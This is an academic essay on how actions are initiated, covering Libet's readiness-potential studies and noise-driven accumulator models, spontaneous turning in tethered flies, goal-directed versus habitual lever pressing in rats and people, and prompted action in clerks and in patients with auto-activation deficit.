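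*The performance of mind* similarly argues that the participants had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of exactly when they would move came late.

The flexing isn't a spontaneous action in the strict sense, because the student has a reason and a prior intention to flex. Only its timing is spontaneous. *Action fluency and conscious intention* reports a definition of volition that lists spontaneity, the absence of an immediate external trigger, and goal-directedness as separate features, and notes that most neuroscientific studies examine just one. In Libet's task, the first two features apply to when the student moves, and the third applies to the movement as a whole, since its goal is to do the task.

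A few movements fit this account less well. In three series, students said that some of their movements had "surprised" them, because they had moved without noticing any urge or intention beforehand. These movements seem similar to unnoticed drumming. But the students were there in order to flex their wrists, and that earlier intention may have been enough to make the movements intentional. Or the movements may have been unintentional and just happened to be what the experimenters wanted at the time. We can't tell from the students' reports which explanation is right.

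### How noise could pick the moment

If the request doesn't fix when a student moves, what does? Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that random fluctuations in brain activity largely do. They adapted a standard model of decisions, in which evidence builds up in an *accumulator* until it reaches a threshold and commits the person to a response. A participant in Libet's task has no evidence about when to move. Her accumulator therefore runs on a weak constant push plus noise. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, its level $x$ changes by

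$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here $I$ is the drive, a steady, mild pressure to move that comes from the participant knowing she should move in every trial. The leak, $k$, drains the accumulator faster the higher its level is. In the noise term, $\xi$ is a new random number at each step, usually between −2 and 2 and as likely to be negative as positive, and the constant $c$ sets the size of the noise. The square root is there because independent random steps partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the time. When $x$ reaches the threshold, the brain commits to moving.

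The values that best fitted the participants' behaviour were $I = 0.11$ and $k = 0.5$, with $c$ set at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, $x$ levels off at $I/k = 0.22$, where the leak balances the drive. This is below the threshold, so the drive alone would never produce a movement.

The published simulations used steps of a thousandth of a second. Steps of a whole second are too coarse for research, but they make the arithmetic easy to do by hand. Each step halves $x$, adds 0.11, then adds $0.1\xi$. Here are two invented runs that start from zero.

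| Second | Level without noise | Run A: $\xi$ | Run A: level | Run B: $\xi$ | Run B: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | +0.5 | 0.160 | −0.4 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.165 | −0.8 | 0.110 | +0.9 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.193 | +0.6 | 0.225 | −0.3 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.206 | +1.2 | 0.343 (moves) | −1.1 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.213 | | | +0.2 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 0.217 | | | +0.7 | 0.270 |
| 7 | 0.218 | | | +1.0 | 0.345 (moves) |

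The drive, leak and threshold are the same in both runs, but one movement comes after four seconds and the other after seven, so no one could have predicted either time from those three values alone.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model on people who performed Libet's task with a button press. They chose the drive, leak and threshold to match how long the participants waited before pressing. With these values, the simulated build-up also closely matched the early part of the readiness potential ($r^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is a perfect match), even though they had not used that part to choose the values.

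In the model, the accepted request works through the drive, which keeps activity in the participant's brain fairly close to the threshold until a fluctuation carries it across. No goal-directed process selects the precise moment. Schurger and colleagues think something similar may happen outside the laboratory, when someone reading a newspaper has put a cup of coffee within reach. Her desire for coffee explains why she will drink sooner or later, but not why she reaches for it now rather than half a second later.

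### Why averaging backwards produces a build-up

In run B, the level rose to 0.235 in second 2 and then fell. No movement followed, so a researcher who keeps only the stretches of recording that end in a movement would not count this as a failed build-up. She aligns the runs at the moment of movement and averages them. Over the last four seconds, the average of A and B is 0.129, 0.145, 0.247 and 0.344. This rise looks like gradual preparation, but all that happened late in both runs was that the noise was positive a few times in a row.

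Selecting only the runs that end in a movement produces much of this pattern. Every such run must be high at the end, and because each level depends partly on the one before, the runs also tend to be fairly high just before the end. Further back, they have less and less in common, so their average is closer to its usual level. If you averaged the temperatures on the days before every unusually hot day, you would probably find a gradual warming too, even though no preparatory process caused it.

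Libet and colleagues considered a model of this kind in 1983. They argued that something would still have to bias the random process when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still start the act before the person was aware of it. The 2012 model suggests that this bias is the drive, which is present from the start of the trial, so nothing special need happen half a second before the movement. The person commits to moving when the level crosses the threshold, perhaps 150 milliseconds before the button press, which is close to when participants report the urge. If so, there is no unconscious head start, because the early part of the build-up wasn't a decision.

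Schurger and colleagues also predicted that if activity constantly drifts up and down, people should respond faster to a click that comes when activity is high. They tested this in an experiment they called "Libetus interruptus", in which participants did the same task, but on some trials an unpredictable click told them to press at once. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative ahead of the fastest third of responses than ahead of the slowest third. Participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't expect, and the experimenters excluded the few trials on which people said they had been about to move anyway. If readiness simply grew with waiting, fast responses would have clustered late in the trials, but they didn't. Schurger and colleagues claimed only that the readiness potential could reflect such fluctuations, and said that their study didn't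 prove it does.

### Disputes since 2012

*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that several independent groups have reproduced and extended Libet's basic result. Dominik, Dostál and colleagues (2018) published data from a further replication, including the participants' own timings, in *EEG data and introspective reports from the Libet׳s experiment replication*. Researchers dispute what the build-up means more actively than whether the result replicates.

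Some evidence still favours preparation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear. Participants could skip the wait whenever they liked in some blocks and were instructed when to skip in others. Recordings from different trials became more alike before the freely timed skips than before the instructed ones, which suggests that a consistent process leads up to self-initiated movement. But accumulator runs that must reach a threshold also become more alike near the end, so this finding alone doesn't rule out an accumulator.

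Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time, and Waiting Time*, revised the accumulator model by replacing its independent random steps with noise that is correlated over time, as noise in the brain is. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, judged the evidence for the model to be only indirect so far.

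It is also unclear how the build-up relates to awareness, partly because two ways of measuring awareness give conflicting results. Gavenas (2023) describes studies that interrupted participants and asked whether they were preparing to move. Those who said yes tended to show a build-up like the readiness potential. But when people reported the time of their intention afterwards, as Libet's students did, their reports didn't correlate with the build-up. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, concluded that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

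Researchers have also looked for the source of slow ramps of activity. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* reports that Gavenas, Maoz and Schurger simulated simple neural networks to explain how action can arise without input from the environment. In *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues (2026) found no sign that the build-up depends on where a person is in the breathing cycle. Aaron Schurger or Uri Maoz co-wrote much of this work, so the accumulator has fewer independent sources of support than it has supporting papers.

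If something like the model is right, an earlier intention and ordinary fluctuations are enough for people to move at a moment they have no reason to prefer, without any special power to start actions. This doesn't refute the initiation view. The model leaves the variation labelled "noise" unexplained, and an initiation theorist could say that this variation includes the agent's settling when to move. But the model reproduces the waiting times without that assumption, and it doesn't imply that the fluctuations are uncaused.

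### Choosing where the money goes

Wrist movements in a laboratory have no important consequences. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues therefore compared arbitrary choices with choices that could send real money to a cause. Participants first rated how much they would like each of 50 non-profit organisations to receive $1,000. They then saw pairs of causes and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided.

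In the deliberate blocks, the participant's key press determined which organisation might receive $1,000. In the arbitrary blocks, each organisation might receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The experimenters used a lottery to pick which donations to make and gave participants a signed commitment to pay. The two organisations' ratings differed by at least four points on a seven-point scale in "easy" pairs and by one point in "hard" pairs. Eighteen participants provided usable data, from up to 360 trials each.

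| Type of choice | Average response time | Choices that matched earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy pair | 2.13 s | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard pair | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy pair | 0.98 s | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard pair | 1.00 s | 49% |

When the choice mattered, people took longer and mostly followed their preferences, especially when one cause clearly appealed to them more. They chose roughly at random when it didn't matter. In the last second before the key press, the voltage in the brain recordings fell almost seven times as steeply for arbitrary choices as for deliberate ones. Fourteen of the 18 participants showed a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, but only five did before deliberate ones.

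Maoz and colleagues think the readiness potential is probably absent before deliberate choices, though they allow that it may only be much weaker. The more cautious reading seems better, because their main statistical test for absence was inconclusive. A second test, with a different baseline for the voltage, favoured absence by about three to one, which is borderline for what researchers usually count as substantial evidence. The evidence is stronger that the readiness potential differs between deliberate and arbitrary choices. The difference remained when the experimenters compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, so the longer thinking time probably doesn't explain it.

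To account for the difference, Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model. In arbitrary choices, a noise-driven accumulator beneath the recording electrode reaches a threshold and triggers the movement, and averaging the recordings backwards from the movement gives a readiness potential. In deliberate choices, another accumulator elsewhere in the brain, driven by how much the person values each option, reaches the threshold. The level of the noise-driven accumulator then varies from one movement to the next, so the average shows only a slight slope. This fits the recordings, but Maoz and colleagues assumed the separation and did not identify where the value-driven accumulator is, calling its location "Region X".

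Trivial and serious decisions may not require separate mechanisms. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* describes voluntary decisions, from choosing a mug to speaking publicly about a social issue, as one kind of process in which people gather evidence for each option until they have enough to commit. If so, trivial and serious decisions might differ mainly in the evidence people gather.

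Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the donation experiment. It is also an imperfect counterpart to Libet's, because participants in both conditions had to respond when a pair of names appeared, so none of the key presses was self-initiated in the way the wrist movements were. And participants thought about the charities for only two seconds, which is very little deliberation compared with choosing a career.

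The result still makes it risky to generalise from movements like those of Libet's students to all action. In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Mele criticises that inference, which some people use to argue that probably no overt action is free. Even if unconscious processes did start the wrist movements, a person who weighs reasons before acting might start her action differently.

The same worry applies to the argument for a special power to start actions, which assumed that idle and well-considered actions are initiated in the same way. The donation experiment gives some reason to doubt this but doesn't settle the question. A later signal, which reflects the motor cortex preparing one hand rather than the other, was indistinguishable between the two kinds of choice. An initiation theorist could locate the start of an action in that shared last stage. But by then, at least in the deliberate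 trials, the participant had usually decided which cause to support, and her reasons had already had much of their influence on the action.

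## A fly with nothing to respond to and a rat at a lever

People in a laboratory move because somebody has asked them to, even when they choose the moment themselves. Nobody can give a fly instructions, so if it turns left while nothing around it changes, it isn't responding to a request. A rat can't explain why it presses a lever, so psychologists have had to work out whether it presses *for* food by watching what makes it stop.

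Psychologists say that a stimulus *elicits* a response, as a puff of air elicits a blink, and that an animal *emits* behaviour it initiates itself. According to Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), the idea of emitted behaviour was central to B. F. Skinner's theory of learning, in which animals emit behaviour unpredictably and rewards automatically strengthen some of it.

### Turning in a white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues tested the assumption that an animal's behaviour is always a response to something. They glued female fruit flies by the head and thorax to tiny copper hooks. The next day, they clamped each hook to a meter in the middle of a drum 58 millimetres across, lit evenly from behind. The fly beat its wings but stayed in place. When it tried to turn, it twisted the hook, and the meter recorded the force. The fly saw plain white all around,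 whatever it did.

A fruit fly in free flight goes fairly straight and then turns sharply, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. An observer can't tell whether it turned because of something it saw. Maye and colleagues analysed half-hour flights from 13 flies in the white drum, where there was nothing to see and any remaining fluctuations in the surroundings were far smaller than the stimuli known to make flies turn. The flies still turned, each at least 300 times. Maye and colleagues call these turns spontaneous, meaning self-initiated.

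(Two further groups of 13 flies could rotate the pattern around them by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe and the other an even pattern of dashes.)

The white drum experiment shows that flies can turn without an outside trigger, but not what produces the turns. The obvious candidate is noise. A brain that only converted input into output would still produce stray movements under constant input if its parts were a little unreliable. Maye and colleagues call this the "robot-hypothesis". To test it, they measured the gaps between turns and compared them with those that various random processes would produce.

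The simplest is a Poisson process, in which the chance of a turn in the next instant is always the same, however long ago the last turn was. If $\lambda$ is the average number of turns per second, the probability that a gap lasts longer than $t$ seconds is

$$P(T > t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

For a fly that averaged one turn per second, only about seven in a thousand gaps between turns would then last more than five seconds. The real flies produced too many long gaps to fit this pattern.

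But the rate of turning might itself drift at random, because the fly becomes more or less restless or because of small uncontrolled disturbances. Statisticians call this a Cox process. When Maye and colleagues simulated one using the flies' own changing rates, it also produced many long gaps between turns. They then compared each sequence of gaps with shuffled versions, which contained the same gaps in a random order. Using a measure of complexity, they could distinguish the flies' sequences from the shuffled versions, but they couldn't do this for the simulated sequences. How long a fly waited before turning therefore depended partly on its earlier waits.

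A random process can have this kind of memory if it consists of a chain of simpler processes, each of which sets the rate of the next. Maye and colleagues tried such chains too. One version produced gaps that depended on much earlier gaps, but less strongly than in the flies.

Finally, they used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, forecast better than linear ones. Forecasts based only on the gaps were poor, but those based on the raw twisting force were much better. Maye and colleagues concluded that the turns come mainly from an unstable nonlinear process in the fly's brain, with some noise added.

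Such a process can be unpredictable without being random. Take a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

After three steps, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 become 0.994 and 0.996, which are still very close. After eight steps, they are 0.45 and 0.72. The rule involves no chance, but anyone who measured the starting value slightly wrong would soon be unable to predict the result.

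The evidence against the simple noise models is fairly strong, but the evidence for a nonlinear replacement is weaker because Maye and colleagues had no working model of the fly. They adapted a simulated agent with three connected nonlinear parts, one of which activated left and right turns. Some settings made its behaviour look like a fly's and others produced the nonlinear signature in its records, but no setting did both. *Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion* reports similar order in larval zebrafish, which in uniform surroundings make strings of turns in one direction before switching to the other. The strings are longer than independent random choices would produce.

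### Being hard to predict

Björn Brembs, one of the four researchers on the fly study, thinks this variability is useful to the animal. His *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) describes how a predator can exploit an animal that is too predictable. A fish that senses a sudden pressure change on one side bends into a C and darts the other way. The tentacled snake triggers this escape with the rear part of its body, so the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches run away from a puff of air, but the exact angle varies so much that a predator can't know where to wait.

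Variable movement also helps an animal search. Maye and colleagues point out that mixing many short flights with a few very long ones is an efficient way to find scarce, randomly scattered food, and the flies' gaps had roughly this distribution. Brembs adds that brains seem to control how variable behaviour is. If an experimenter heats a tethered fly whenever it turns left, the fly turns left less often. In walking flies, silencing certain neurons deep in the brain removed a similar pattern from the timing of their activity.

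This makes it plausible that evolution favoured variable turning, but it doesn't show that a fly in the white drum turns *in order to* achieve something. Pupils widen in dim light because this helped our ancestors see, but no one widens their pupils with that aim. Maye and colleagues suggest that the flies were trying to escape, but they assume this from the artificial situation and never tested it. Testing it would require changing what turning leads to, or how much the fly wants that result, and seeing whether the turning changes. The heated flies show that turning *can* depend on its consequences, but not that it did in the white drum, where turning had none.

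Complicated timing doesn't show that an animal has a goal, because systems without goals can have it too. The robot study *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* found that a fully deterministic mechanism, following only its own internal laws, could produce varied behaviour whose source an observer couldn't identify. The weather, which has no goals, is hard to predict for similar reasons.

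Brembs's claim that the fly's behaviour lies between chance and necessity supports the initiation view less than it seems to. He means that a lawful process amplifies tiny disturbances, some of which may be random, so events inside the fly cause its behaviour. For Helen Steward, an agent must settle something that earlier events left open, and an unstable process that follows fixed rules leaves nothing open, however badly we predict it. If chance disturbances do leave something open, initiation theorists still have to show that the fly settles it.

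### Making the food unattractive

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. After some practice it presses steadily. It may press because it has learned that pressing brings food, and it wants food. Or the food may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the lever now triggers the press without any thought of food. As long as the rat likes the pellets, both explanations predict that it will press.

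*Outcome devaluation* tests whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food that it wants or because the lever sets off the press. The experimenter trains the rat to press for food, takes the lever away, and makes the food unattractive. Then she brings back the lever and counts the presses, without delivering any food. If the rat presses because it expects food that it wants, it should now press less. If the lever sets off the press, the rat should press as before, because making the food unattractive hasn't changed the link between the lever and the press.

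In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested the effect of devaluing a food that rats had earned by pressing a lever. As Perez and Dickinson (2019) explain in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, hungry rats could earn one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, by pressing, and received the other kind free, whatever they did. The experimenters then removed access to the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When the lever returned, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

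Both groups had eaten both foods and been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson confirmed in later tests that the aversions were about equally strong. Because no pellets arrived during the lever test, the rats couldn't learn from it that pressing produced a food they now disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food.

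Perez and Dickinson describe such behaviour as based on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the result, which is close to how Davidson explained turning on the light in order to see. A sceptic could say that the rats have only a learned association between pressing and pellets, which falls short of a belief. But even that association must be about the outcome, because otherwise a change in the pellets' value would not have reduced the pressing. The test is therefore good evidence that the rats have a goal, though it doesn't show how much of a mind is needed to have one.

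### Making the press unnecessary

A rat might also stop pressing because pressing no longer makes any difference. Psychologists test this with *contingency degradation*, in which they leave the food as attractive as ever but weaken the connection between action and outcome. They usually measure the connection by

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

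*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a procedure in which the first press in any second had a 0.05 probability of producing a pellet. During degradation, each second without a press had the same probability of producing one, which makes $\Delta P$ zero. A rat would get about three pellets a minute whether it pressed every second or not at all, so a rat that presses to get food would have no reason to continue.

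Free food also makes an animal less hungry, which could reduce pressing by itself. Experimenters control for this by giving a different reward free in comparison sessions. In *Controlling one's world*, for example, primates that touched a screen for one juice received another juice free. The free juice was about as filling, but they still had to touch the screen to get the first one.

Rats can pass this test too. *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior* reports that 17 rats from a control strain later pressed a lever whose link to food was intact more than one whose link the experimenters had weakened. Eleven rats from a strain used to model attention deficit hyperactivity disorder pressed both about equally, so rats don't always show this preference.

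A goal-directed action should be sensitive to both devaluation and degradation, but an animal can pass one test and fail the other. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, cite studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures no longer adjusted to degradation but still adjusted to devaluation.

### How an action becomes a habit

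In this literature, a *habit* is behaviour that a cue or situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Someone who has moved her mugs to a new cupboard and then opens the old one is acting out of habit. She still wants a mug, but she opens the old cupboard because of where she is standing, not as a way of getting one.

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) report in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* that devaluing the food the rats had earned reduced pressing only in the group with 100 rewarded presses.

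The number of presses may not be what matters most. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat with long training presses at such a steady rate that it no longer experiences how pressing more or less affects the amount of food. If so, it should also matter how the experimenter arranges the rewards. On a *ratio schedule*, every press has the same chance of paying. On an *interval schedule*, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If $B$ is the number of presses per minute, Perez and Dickinson give the number of rewards per minute, $Y$, as

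$$Y_{\text{ratio}} = nB \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{interval}} = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

Here $n$ is the chance that a press produces a pellet, $t$ is the interval setting, and $a$ depends on the conditions of the experiment. The exact interval formula is still under debate. Suppose that $n$ is 1/20 and that $t$ and $a$ are both 1. A rat that speeds up from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its pellet rate on the ratio schedule, from 0.5 to 1 a minute. On the interval schedule, the rate rises only from 0.91 to 0.95.

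Dickinson and colleagues tested this in 1983 by matching rats on the two schedules, first for the chance that a press produced a reward and then for the rate of reward. Both times, devaluing the reward reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. The results in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* fit the same explanation. The rats in that study pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule, and after at least 100 sessions they still pressed less when they had just had alcohol.

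Having alternatives also helps to keep behaviour goal-directed. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch butterfly pictures on a screen to see cartoon clips. Half could choose between two butterflies that led to different cartoons, and half saw only one butterfly at a time. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by playing its three clips five times. In a later test where no clips played, the children who had chosen between butterflies preferred the one for the other cartoon, but those who had seen one butterfly at a time did not.

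Even a goal-directed rat may be partly following a habit. The rats in the early devaluation studies still pressed the lever a little for food they would have refused, and Dickinson later speculated that this remaining pressing was habitual. The terms "goal-directed" and "habitual" are probably better applied to the processes that control behaviour than to each individual press.

### The trouble with making habits in people

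In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues appeared to show the same change in people. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing.

Later experiments mostly failed to replicate Tricomi's result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's finding. Eva Pool and colleagues at several laboratories also found no effect of longer training, as did Rani Gera and colleagues, who used a brain scanner as Tricomi had. In both studies, most participants kept pressing even after brief training, and both groups suggested that people had formed habits within a day.

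In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a more mundane explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings immediately, so being full gave them no reason to stop collecting. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that gold would now reduce their earnings. Among the 107 people they analysed, longer training made no difference, and most behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who kept pressing for gold were more likely to have misunderstood the warning. In the snack data from Pool and Gera, people also kept pressing more when eating had done less to reduce their desire for the snack.

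Molinero and colleagues used contingency degradation in three experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 participants. A shape appeared on a screen, and pressing the right key in a given second earned coins with a probability of 0.6. Not pressing earned nothing. Participants practised much more with one shape than with another, then completed blocks in which pressing still earned coins with a probability of 0.6, but *not* pressing earned them with a probability of 0.9. In the first experiment, pressing fell from about 90% of the seconds to below 40% for both shapes, and the much-practised presses were no harder to give up.

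These results don't show that people lack habits. Holding back a single key press may be too easy for a habit to interfere, and habits do appear when experimenters rush people. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had learned new key assignments fell back on the old ones when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. People may often have both a habit and a goal, and act on the goal if they have time. The money and coin experiments also come from the same research group in Málaga, so it would be good for other laboratories to repeat them.

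### A cue can trigger an action that has a goal

Behaviour that follows a cue can still have a goal. A habit differs from a goal-directed action because it follows a cue and doesn't adjust when the outcome stops being worth having.

*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports an experiment in which each trial began when a lever slid into the rat's chamber. The rats soon pressed on nearly every trial. After one session, they pressed less if they had just eaten their fill of the food that pressing used to bring. With more sessions, they rapidly became insensitive to the food's value. The cue was the same throughout, so its presence can't explain why the presses were goal-directed at first and habitual later. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats likewise pressed whichever of two levers went with the current signal, but an aversion to the food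 didn't change how much they pressed until the food returned.

| Behaviour | Outside trigger? | Test for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fly turning in the white drum | None that anyone could identify | Not tested |
| Rat pressing a lever that is always there, after 100 rewarded presses | None for the particular press | Passed devaluation |
| Rat pressing when the lever slides in, after one session | The lever's arrival | Passed devaluation |
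| Rat pressing when the lever slides in, after more sessions | The lever's arrival | Failed devaluation |

Cued presses have also passed the other test. Molinero's participants pressed only when a shape was on the screen, and they pressed much less once not pressing earned them more. These participants were people rather than rats, and a single experiment that ran both tests on the same cued press would be more convincing. Still, there is no sign that a cue prevents behaviour from passing either test.

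The devaluation test doesn't depend on whether the rat could have ignored the lever. Perhaps it could, and an initiation theorist may insist that the rat therefore initiates its press too. The lever's arrival explains why the rat presses at that moment, but we have to mention the food to explain why it presses less after a large meal.

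## People who act when asked: following an order, and patients who act only on request

A rat can start pressing a lever because the lever has appeared, even though the rat is pressing for food. With people, the trigger is often a request. A clerk in an insurance office files whatever her colleagues hand her and nothing else. At work the prompt conditional is true of her, because if someone asks her to file a letter, she files it. But it is also true of a working vending machine, which drops a packet of crisps when someone presses the button for crisps. The clerk is plainly an agent and the machine plainly isn't, so the difference must lie in what makes the conditional true of each.

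### Four readings of "if prompted to V, then V"

A conditional such as "if someone presses the button, the vending machine delivers crisps" may describe only a regularity between input and output. Pressing the button releases a catch, and the crisps fall. We can explain every delivery by the button and the mechanism, without mentioning anything the machine is trying to do.

The request may instead prompt someone to use an ability. Someone asks a retired pianist to play a piece she learned at twenty, and she finds that she still can. She can play it on a stiff piano or in an echoing hall, so her ability covers more than one fixed series of movements. She also had this ability during the years when nobody asked her to play.

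Or the person may have a conditional intention, like Libet's students, who agreed to flex whenever the urge came. When the clerk took the job, she decided to file whatever came to her, so she needn't decide again each time a letter arrives.

Finally, she may have the goal of complying and do V to achieve it. Last week her manager wanted her to file letters by date, and this week he wants them filed by surname. She has no preference of her own, but she switches because she was filing by date only to do what he wanted.

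The last two readings are easy to confuse. Suppose a guest who loves singing comes to a party with a conditional intention to sing if asked. His goal is to sing, and the request is merely his excuse. Conversely, when a stranger asks a man the time and he looks at his watch to oblige her, his goal is to comply, though he formed no intention in advance.

More than one reading can be true of the same person. All four are true of the clerk, because her ability, intention and goal together explain the regularity.

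### Telling the readings apart

On an ordinary day, all four readings predict that the clerk will file the letter. They come apart when something goes wrong.

Suppose the office replaces its cabinets with a scanner. Her skill with drawers and folders is now useless, and if requests merely released that skill, she would have nothing to offer. If she intends to file what she gets, or wants to do what her manager asks, she has a reason to learn how the scanner works. Other changes separate the readings further:

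| Reading | The drawer is stuck | The policy number on the request doesn't exist | The manager withdraws the request halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare regularity | Repeats the usual movement, or stops | Does nothing, or does something irrelevant | Carries on, unless withdrawal is an input with its own fixed output |
| Released ability | Adjusts the movement as far as the skill allows | Has nothing to exercise | No clear prediction |
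| Conditional intention | Finds another way, or comes back after lunch | Tries, then reports that it can't be done | Depends on why she formed the intention |
| Goal of complying | Finds another way that would suit the manager | Works out what he meant, or asks | Stops |

The last column distinguishes the clerk from the singer. The clerk puts the letter down if the order is withdrawn. If the host changes his mind while the singer is getting to his feet, the singer will be disappointed and may sing anyway.

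Refusals are harder to interpret, since even a vending machine rejects bent coins. Suppose a manager asks a clerk to file an accident report under a false name so that inspectors won't find it. She refuses, but would readily file it under its proper name. Her refusal is informative because it depends on what the filing would bring about. It shows that she weighs requests against other things she cares about, so complying isn't her only goal. Someone who never refuses may also have the goal of complying. A clerk who filed the report under the false name might have that goal but care too little about anything else.

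No single test is conclusive, because an engineer who expects the chute to jam can build a second one. The tests are more convincing when nobody prepared the system for the change, and when the system copes with many different changes.

### Deciding in advance and leaving the start to a cue

Psychologists call one kind of conditional intention an *implementation intention*. Peter Gollwitzer contrasts these with goal intentions. A goal intention, such as "I intend to exercise more", names a result but leaves open when and how to pursue it. An implementation intention, such as "If I get home before six, I will run round the park", ties a particular response to a particular situation. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), people who form such plans delegate control over starting the action to the situation they have specified. The plan strongly links the cue to the response.

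Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that having a plan had an average effect of $d = 0.65$ on whether people reached their goals. Here $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

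A later, much larger analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 on thought, feeling and behaviour. By the same calculation, the average person who planned did better than 61% to 75% of those who did not. The top of that range is close to the 2006 average, so some of the benefits are probably smaller than that average suggested. Effects were larger when plans had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

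A response that someone has prepared in this way can be automatic in how it starts and still be intended, because it carries out what the person set out to do. Suppose a woman plans one night to post a letter when she passes the postbox on her way to work. The next morning she is deep in a phone call, and she drops the letter in without pausing her conversation. She makes no decision at the postbox, and in that respect the posting resembles a habit, though habits usually take repetition and she made this link with a single decision. She also posts the letter intentionally, since she is carrying out her plan.

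The link could still operate after the goal is gone. Suppose she hears at breakfast that the letter is no longer needed. If she walks past the postbox, her goal still controls the response, but if she posts the letter anyway, the postbox has triggered a slip. The larger effects among highly motivated people suggest that such plans usually continue to serve a goal, since a purely mechanical link should work equally well however much people want the result. But this evidence is indirect, because motivated people may also make their plans more carefully.

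The examples of the woman with the letter and the guest offered candies both weaken the argument against prompted systems. Passing the postbox prompted the woman to post her letter, but only because she had decided that it should. We therefore need to know how the trigger came to have its effect before we can judge whether she initiated the action. If a hypnotist had created the link without her agreement, we would have more reason to doubt that posting the letter was her own doing.

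### Patients who wait for a question

The clerk could go home early, and the woman with the letter could have chosen another postbox. Some people with brain damage seem to depend on prompts much more than these two do.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes on both sides of his brain changed him within weeks. He would sit in front of his neurologist, motionless and silent, for as long as the neurologist waited. When the neurologist asked him a question, he answered briefly and very appropriately. If asked what he had been thinking about, he would reply that he had "no idea, no question, no thought at all". In seven years of follow-up, he never started a conversation with the neurologist. His memory was intact and he wasn't depressed, though he did badly on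 a test that requires discovering a sorting rule.

His condition is called *auto-activation deficit*; older names include *psychic akinesia* and *athymhormia*. It usually follows damage on both sides to the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain, though damage to connected regions can produce a similar picture. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who had recovered from brain poisoning with normal intellect and at most mild movement problems, but who were inert until somebody stimulated them.

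Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, later defined the syndrome by a lack of "spontaneous" (self-initiated) mental activation, which shows in behaviour, thought and feeling. Outside stimulation can reverse it completely and restore normal patterns of response. Patients typically report that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

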